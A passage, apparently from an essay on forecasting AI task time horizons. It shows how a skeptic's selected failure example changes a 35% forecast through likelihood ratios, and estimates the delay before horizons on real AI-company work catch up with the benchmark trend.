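| Tasks tried until one succeeds | 1.0 | 26% |

A skeptic then publishes an example of the same model failing badly at a 500-hour task. If the skeptic also tried 20 tasks and picked a failure, the forecast should stay at 35%, because a model that succeeds 20% of the time is almost certain to fail at least once. If the skeptic chose a single task in advance, the likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.95, or 0.84, and the forecast falls to 31%.

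The forecast would be much lower if the question were about ordinary work inside an AI company. Naam's ratio of 33 for OpenAI equals about five doublings. If the same gap exists at 50% success and both horizons double every four months, the horizon on real work would reach 500 hours about 20 months after the benchmark horizon does. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown more slowly than the benchmark trend, which would lengthen the delay.
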